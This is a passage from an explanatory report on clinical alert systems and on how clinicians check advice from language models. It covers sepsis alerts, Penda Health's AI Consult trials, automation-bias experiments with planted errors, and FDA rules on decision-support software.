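Some of the remaining fall could have other causes. Treatment may have improved for unrelated reasons, or the group of patients with high scores may have changed in ways the adjustment missed. For example, if staff began to measure vital signs more often, the software would record more brief spikes in the score, and patients with brief spikes are less likely to die.

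Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* lists staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic team notifications as likely contributors to the result, along with the score. The study can't separate their effects, so a hospital that buys the score but skips the training may not get the same result.

Sending alerts straight to the team makes sense for this score because it often gives little warning. In the Yale comparison, Edelson and colleagues found that a threshold of 54 gave a median warning of one hour before the patient deteriorated, counting missed cases as no warning. If a busy nurse has to notice the alert, visit the patient and phone the team, those steps can take up much of that hour.

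The drawback is that the team sees the false alarms. At that threshold, only 14.5% of high scores were followed within 24 hours by death on the ward or transfer to intensive care. The simpler National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can add up by hand from vital signs, reached 19.1% at a threshold with nearly the same false-positive rate. AgileMD's eCART did best, at 23.3%, but Edelson has a stake in the company, so an independent comparison would be useful.

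### Remote nurses and colored scores

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) describes a system at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California that sent alerts based on deterioration risk scores to specially trained nurses in a remote office. Ward staff never saw the raw alerts. The remote nurses reviewed the patient's chart and, if they were concerned, called a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who examined the patient and spoke to the doctor.

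Nineteen hospitals adopted the system one after another. Escobar and colleagues compared patients who triggered alerts with patients at hospitals still without the system whose scores would have triggered one. After adjustment, the risk of dying within 30 days was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10 to 22%). This comparison is more convincing than the one for TREWS because it doesn't depend on who answered an alert. But the hospitals did not adopt the system in random order, and Edelson and colleagues note that the study did not show an improvement in care processes that would explain the lower mortality.

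Remote screening moves the work of rejecting false alerts to nurses who have time for it and can become skilled at it, but it doesn't make the score more accurate. A ward nurse might see a true alert once a month, while a remote nurse who covers many wards sees them often enough to learn what they look like. However, the remote nurse can't see or touch the patient and may reject an alert that a glance at the patient would have confirmed.

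Arkansas HIMSS's *Sepsis case study* (2024) describes a similar pilot, in which a virtual nurse screens high-risk patients and judges each sepsis alert. The health system's ratio of actual to expected sepsis deaths fell from 1.12 to 0.81 in two years. The virtual nurse can't have caused much of this drop, because only two facilities had one and 24 of the system's 28 sites improved.

A passive display shows a patient's deterioration score without interrupting staff. At Houston Methodist, a color-coded score updates every 15 minutes on the patient's summary page, and staff can add it to their patient lists. CONCERN also shows its score as a color, so its trial is the best evidence that a display without a pop-up can help. RWJBarnabas combined a color-coded display with alerts. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15 drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* describes green for scores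 up to 30, yellow for 31 to 59 and red from 60, with alerts going to the rapid response team rather than to the patient's own nurse or doctor.

No randomized trial has compared these arrangements. Kaiser and RWJBarnabas used different scores for different patients, so their reductions of 16% and 18% don't show which design works better.

### Why clinicians dismiss sepsis alerts

Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues (2024), in *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, interviewed five nurses and five resident doctors in Chicago who used the first version of the Epic model. They dismissed alerts for several reasons:

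- Their own assessment of the patient disagreed with the alert.
- Staff were already evaluating the patient for sepsis.
- The alert interrupted something urgent.
- The patient belonged to another team.

Only the first of these is a disagreement about the diagnosis. In the other cases, the alert may be correct and the dismissal reasonable. Alerts after surgery were especially predictable, and constant alerts in intensive care added to stress. The alert also didn't show why it had fired, and staff couldn't reopen it once closed. One nurse said this made it hard to discuss the patient with the doctor.

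Hijjawi and Ssentongo found the same complaints in a survey about a different, rule-based sepsis alert at Penn State's hospital. Of 67 trainee doctors who found the tools unhelpful, 75% said alerts fired for patients who clearly didn't have sepsis, and 69% said they fired for patients already being treated. Only 14% of trainees answered the survey, so it probably attracted those with the strongest opinions.

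The Penn State alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the patient's chart. Doctors could silence it temporarily by recording why the patient didn't need treatment, but 45% of those familiar with the alert didn't know this. A third of the dissatisfied trainees asked for an "already being treated" option, which the alert lacked. A doctor who had already started antibiotics therefore had to ignore the alert or give a false reason.

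A menu that records the doctor's opinion can also help test a new model. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) reports such a test at two emergency departments that switched models in August 2024. The hospitals already used COMPOSER, which predicts sepsis four to six hours before it becomes apparent. When COMPOSER was uncertain, the new version, COMPOSER-LLM, had a language model read the clinical notes and refine the prediction. For example, a patient's fast pulse might be due to a panic attack that is recorded in the notes but not in the coded data.

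Clinicians answered 25 to 30% of alerts with "no infection suspected" before the change and 18 to 22% afterward. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Although clinicians dismissed a smaller share of alerts after the change, the number they dismissed each month may have risen. The departments recorded 2,539 alerts in the 20 months before the change and 1,978 in the 8 months after it, so the monthly average nearly doubled, from about 127 to 247. If those counts include every alert, "no infection suspected" responses rose from about 35 to about 50 a month. The new model may have found more patients with real infections, or the departments may have become busier.

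The response also records a clinician's opinion at one moment, not a diagnosis. Clinicians might choose "no infection suspected" less often because the alerts are better, or because they trust a system that analyzes the notes and so question its alerts less. Checking a sample of charts from both periods would help distinguish these explanations.

### When a nurse may not override the alert

Nurses often see a sepsis alert first, but they may not have the authority to dismiss it. In 2023, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California told the Wall Street Journal about an alert for a patient with leukemia. She was sure it was wrong, because leukemia can raise the white cell count. The hospital's rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and she said she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the patient's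 blood, although the draw carried a small risk of infection and the test added to his bill.

One nurse's account doesn't show how common such rules are. One argument for them is that missed sepsis can kill within hours, while an unnecessary blood test usually does little harm. They also protect patients when a nurse has stopped reading the alerts. But if nurses comply with every alert, the log shows excellent acceptance and none of the disagreements that could reveal a faulty alert.

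Such a rule can also burden doctors. At Penn State, a third of the trainees who knew of the alert said that nurses also contacted them about patients whose pop-ups they saw themselves. If a nurse has to call a doctor about every alert and the PPV is 13%, 87% of the calls concern a patient who doesn't have sepsis.

Kaiser's remote nurses, by contrast, had the job of rejecting false alerts. A hospital could give experienced ward nurses part of that authority. For example, a nurse could examine the patient, record why she doubts the alert and postpone the blood test for an hour. A doctor would come at once if the patient's blood pressure dropped at all. The hospital could then review the postponed cases to see how often the nurses were right.

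## Clinicians checking advice from language models

A language model is software, such as ChatGPT, that writes text in response to text. Most of its diagnoses are right, so a doctor who checks them is looking for the few that are wrong. This differs from checking sepsis alerts, where most are false and a nurse is looking for the few true ones.

When clinicians check a language model's draft, the typical mistake is to accept an error, because the drafts are usually right. Researchers call this automation bias if other available information shows that the computer's advice is wrong. Medication alerts are about orders that clinicians have already chosen, and they are usually wrong, so the typical mistake is to dismiss a true warning.

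With both alerts and model-written drafts, the easiest response is usually the right one. A doctor can dismiss an alert or sign a draft with one click, while changing an order or rewriting a draft takes more work. But she usually sees a medication alert after she has made a decision, and may read a model's diagnosis before she has one of her own to compare it with.

### Why a high acceptance rate says little about vigilance

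Suppose a language model produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong. A reviewer catches 12 of the errors and rejects no correct outputs, so she accepts 988, or 98.8%. The table compares her with a perfect reviewer and with one who reads nothing.

| | Perfect reviewer | Catches 12 of 20 errors | Accepts everything unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs accepted | 98.0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Errors accepted | 0 | 8 | 20 |
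| Share of acceptances that are justified | 100% | 99.2% | 98.0% |

The acceptance rates differ by at most two percentage points, which is also the share of outputs that are wrong. A reviewer who rejected 12 outputs at random would also accept 98.8%, but would usually catch none of the errors. An acceptance rate is therefore as poor a measure of vigilance as a high override rate.

Checking a sample of accepted outputs has the same weakness as reviewing a sample of overrides. A random sample of 300 of the 988 would contain only two or three errors on average.

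### AI Consult at Penda Health

The closest live test took place at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for mistakes in the clinician's notes and plans. The tool checks the clinician's work, as a medication alert does, so the study is only indirect evidence about clinicians checking a model's drafts.

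Clinicians had to press a button to use the first version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs in the background whenever the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications. It then shows one of three signals:

- **Green:** a checkmark, meaning no concerns.
- **Yellow:** a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red:** a pop-up that she must view and acknowledge before continuing.

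A red alert is therefore a soft stop.

Penda set the thresholds mainly by giving the model written definitions and examples of each color. Missing vital signs triggered a red alert. Missing details of the patient's history did too at first, but Penda found that this produced too many alerts and relaxed the rule. Testers also found a loop in which acknowledging one red alert made the software check the next, unfinished part of the record and show another red alert.

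From 30 January to 18 April 2025, 57 clinicians at 15 clinics had the tool and 49 did not. Penda assigned them randomly within each clinic. For the 49 without it, the software recorded its alerts but did not show them. The abstract reports 39,849 visits, but the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows the results from March onward, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

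| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5%) | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8%) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2%) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3%) | 13.9 |

The treatment figures imply that the panel found an error in about 57% of visits without the tool. Such a high rate suggests that "error" included many shortcomings unlikely to injure anyone. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether there was a treatment error (kappa 0.22). The panel saw only the notes, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

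When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, and its employees helped analyze the results and write the paper.

### Red alerts that clinicians left standing

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with at least one red signal, which it called the "left in red" rate. If a clinician changed her plan after an alert, the model checked the new plan and usually returned yellow or green. The rate started at 35 to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts made little difference at first.

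Penda then made the software faster and coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had collected the medication. Managers also told each clinician how her left-in-red rate ranked among her colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group.

The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month (95% confidence interval −3.0 to 11.1%) and 12.7% afterward. Coaching and ranking may have caused much of this difference, but Penda introduced them along with the faster software, and nobody tested them separately. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved did not sustain any improvement, so the feedback may not have helped those who most needed it.

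Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the model rated any part of the record red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed at 45 to 50% in the other group.

Ranking clinicians by their responses made more sense at Penda than it would for drug alerts, because reviewers found a treatment error in 68% of visits whose treatment plan was left in red, compared with 34% of those left in green. But a clinician who trusts the green checkmark may stop looking for the errors that remain in those plans. For tests, the colors did not distinguish good decisions from bad ones.

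### A randomized trial with patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the tool in a trial at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to emergency care or a missed diagnosis.

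Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions partly because the two groups had a different mix of clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

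Reviewers did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool. This fits the earlier study and shows that rated errors can be only weakly linked to patient outcomes. If more than half of visits contain a treatment error but only 2% end in treatment failure, a tool can prevent many errors without visibly changing the failure rate.

Six Kenyan family physicians examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged the model's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's decision justified in only 284 cases.

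In the Seoul emergency department, where dismissing most alerts was appropriate, reviewers judged a far larger share of responses appropriate than at Penda. At Penda, partial compliance seems to have been a larger problem than ignoring alerts. A clinician may, for example, stop an unneeded antibiotic but not order the recommended test. Even if the panel faulted all 232 clinicians who ignored the advice, it must also have faulted at least 484 of the 768 decisions to follow some or all of it.

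One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant, which a specialist later confirmed. The trial was too small to show how often this happens.

### Physicians given flawed advice

Researchers can measure automation bias directly by planting errors in a model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult advice from GPT-4o. The advice available to half of the physicians contained deliberate errors for three of the patients.

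| | Unaltered advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Adjusted difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

If the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants did so. The course evidently did not fully protect physicians from the errors. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group, or whether flawed advice is worse than none, because it had no group without the model.

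A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether two cues could reduce physicians' overreliance on a model's advice. Its 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was flawed in three cases for everyone. Half of the physicians also saw the cues. The first was the model's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The second was a rating of the advice for each case, shown as a number and a traffic light. The researchers calculated it from the ratings of three other language models.

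Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which cue helped. Some physicians may also have relied on the traffic light instead of checking the advice themselves. Relying on it would work only if the other models did not make the same mistake.

In August 2026, Orson Xu and colleagues published a study of skin diagnosis with help from a language model. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, nearly 800 people took part, from members of the public to primary care physicians. When the model was wrong, its explanations lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, but even physicians deferred more when they saw the model's answer before forming their own. A hospital could ask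 for the doctor's diagnosis first, though this would take up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

All of these experiments used invented or selected cases. In the two trials with planted errors, the physicians assigned to receive flawed advice got wrong advice half the time, compared with 2% in the worked example. Frequent errors might make physicians more vigilant, and AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a system rarely errs. The trials could therefore understate how often clinicians miss errors in daily use.

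### When citations make wrong answers convincing

A model can cite sources so that physicians can check its answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from a system built on the model Llama 4 Scout, with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own.

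The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The errors in the system's answers were genuine rather than planted. The table shows what physicians did when they disagreed with the system and either the physician or the system was right.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the system's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
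| Physician right, system wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Relying on the citations was reasonable. On questions rated by three physicians, the system was right 93% of the time when at least two of them found a supporting citation and 66% of the time otherwise. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

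Those 23 cases are a small sample, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers had convincing citations. A physician who already found an answer persuasive may have been more inclined to read the source as supporting it. Still, the study shows that a doctor can become more confident in a wrong answer after checking the evidence.

### Whether vigilance can keep patients safe

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that hospitals should not depend on clinicians' watchfulness to make AI safe. BMJ Future Health (2026) raises a similar objection to keeping a "clinician in the loop", which gives oversight to people already short of time and attention. Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, calls the burden on physicians "almost superhuman" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025).

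If checking an output takes one minute, the reviewer in the worked example spends 83 minutes for each error she catches. If a better model made only five errors per 1,000 outputs and she caught the same share of them, she would spend about five and a half hours for each error caught. Few people could stay attentive for that long with so little to find.

Better models can make patients safer even as reviewers get worse. If a model's errors fall from 20 to five while the reviewer's catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, she misses four errors instead of eight, but most of the safety now comes from the model. A hospital that doesn't measure the model's error rate and the reviewer's catch rate separately may overestimate how much its reviewers protect patients, and it could be unprepared if a software update made the model worse.

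Supporters of clinician review argue that its results depend on how hospitals design it. Korom and colleagues attribute AI Consult's effect partly to its fit with clinicians' work and to Penda's coaching. In the traffic-light trial, the intervention improved physicians' scores without changing the advice. Adler-Milstein and colleagues also suggest ways to design better oversight, so they disagree with supporters of review mainly about how much safety it can provide.

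*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with a language model than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion. But physicians with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone. If that held in practice, the physician's review would add little to diagnostic accuracy on typical cases. Review could still help when the physician has information the model lacks, such as how ill the patient looks.

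According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price proposes that hospitals and regulators give clinicians limited, clearly defined oversight roles for now, with training and monitoring. In the long term, he wants regulators to evaluate medical AI as an independent tool that can work safely without constant supervision. That would require much stronger evidence about the model, but it would avoid relying on checks that clinicians don't have time to make.

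### Independent review in US device law

US law treats some decision-support software differently because a clinician can check its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain software from the legal definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exclusion in its guidance. The current version is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January. Software has to meet four criteria, which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) also sets out:

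1. It does not process medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information.
3. Its purpose is to support health professionals, or give them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes letting them "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

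Software that fails any of these criteria can still reach the market, but the FDA regulates it as a device (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). This gives developers a strong reason to present their products' advice as something clinicians can check.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers disclose the software's intended use, intended patients, and required inputs, and how they developed and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. The agency also considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is, according to The National Law Review. A doctor with minutes to act has little chance to review the reasoning behind a warning, so software for emergencies is more likely to count as a device.

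The 2026 revision is also more explicit than the 2022 version in permitting software that gives a single recommendation, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. A single recommendation is quicker to read than a list, but it gives the doctor fewer options to consider.

The fourth criterion concerns the software's intended purpose, and a developer can meet it without showing that clinicians catch errors. Chanda and colleagues' system let physicians inspect its sources, but convincing citations made them more likely to accept wrong answers. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding (2026)* concludes from earlier research that almost all kinds of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. A stricter test would give clinicians both correct and incorrect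 recommendations and measure how many of each they accept.

### Which alert findings carry over

Researchers have tested two ideas from alert design with language models, but neither on its own. One is tiered interruption, which AI Consult used by interrupting only for red alerts. The Penda studies compared the whole tool with no tool, not with a version that interrupted for everything. The traffic-light trial came closer to an isolated test because both groups saw the same kind of flawed advice, but it added the model's benchmark accuracy at the same time.

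The second is feedback. Penda's clinicians left fewer red alerts unresolved after coaching and peer ranking, while the group without alerts did not change. This suggests that such feedback can get clinicians to follow good advice. People who check a model's drafts would instead need feedback that helps them reject bad advice, which a ranking by acceptance rate would not teach them.

Three other ideas remain extrapolations:

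- **Visible justification.** This method reduced unneeded antibiotic prescriptions, but asking for a reason at every accepted draft would waste effort, because 98% of the drafts in the worked example are correct. A hospital could ask only when a doctor accepts advice that a second check has flagged.
- **Retiring low-value prompts.** Penda relaxed its rules on missing history because clinicians were getting too many red alerts. It did not test whether this made them more attentive to the remaining ones.
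- **Seeded test cases.** A hospital could mix known errors into the outputs that clinicians review and count how many they catch, much as the Leapfrog test uses dangerous orders to check software. The trials with planted errors show that this can measure automation bias, but not that routine testing would make clinicians more careful.

Seeding, or planting known errors among the model's outputs, would at least solve the problem that real errors are rare. In the worked example, a hospital would have to check 1,000 outputs to find 20 real errors, but it can plant 20 at any time. If a reviewer caught 12 of those, her true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so the hospital would have to combine results from many reviewers or repeat the test. It would also need to make the planted errors as subtle as the model's own and withdraw each one before it could affect a patient.
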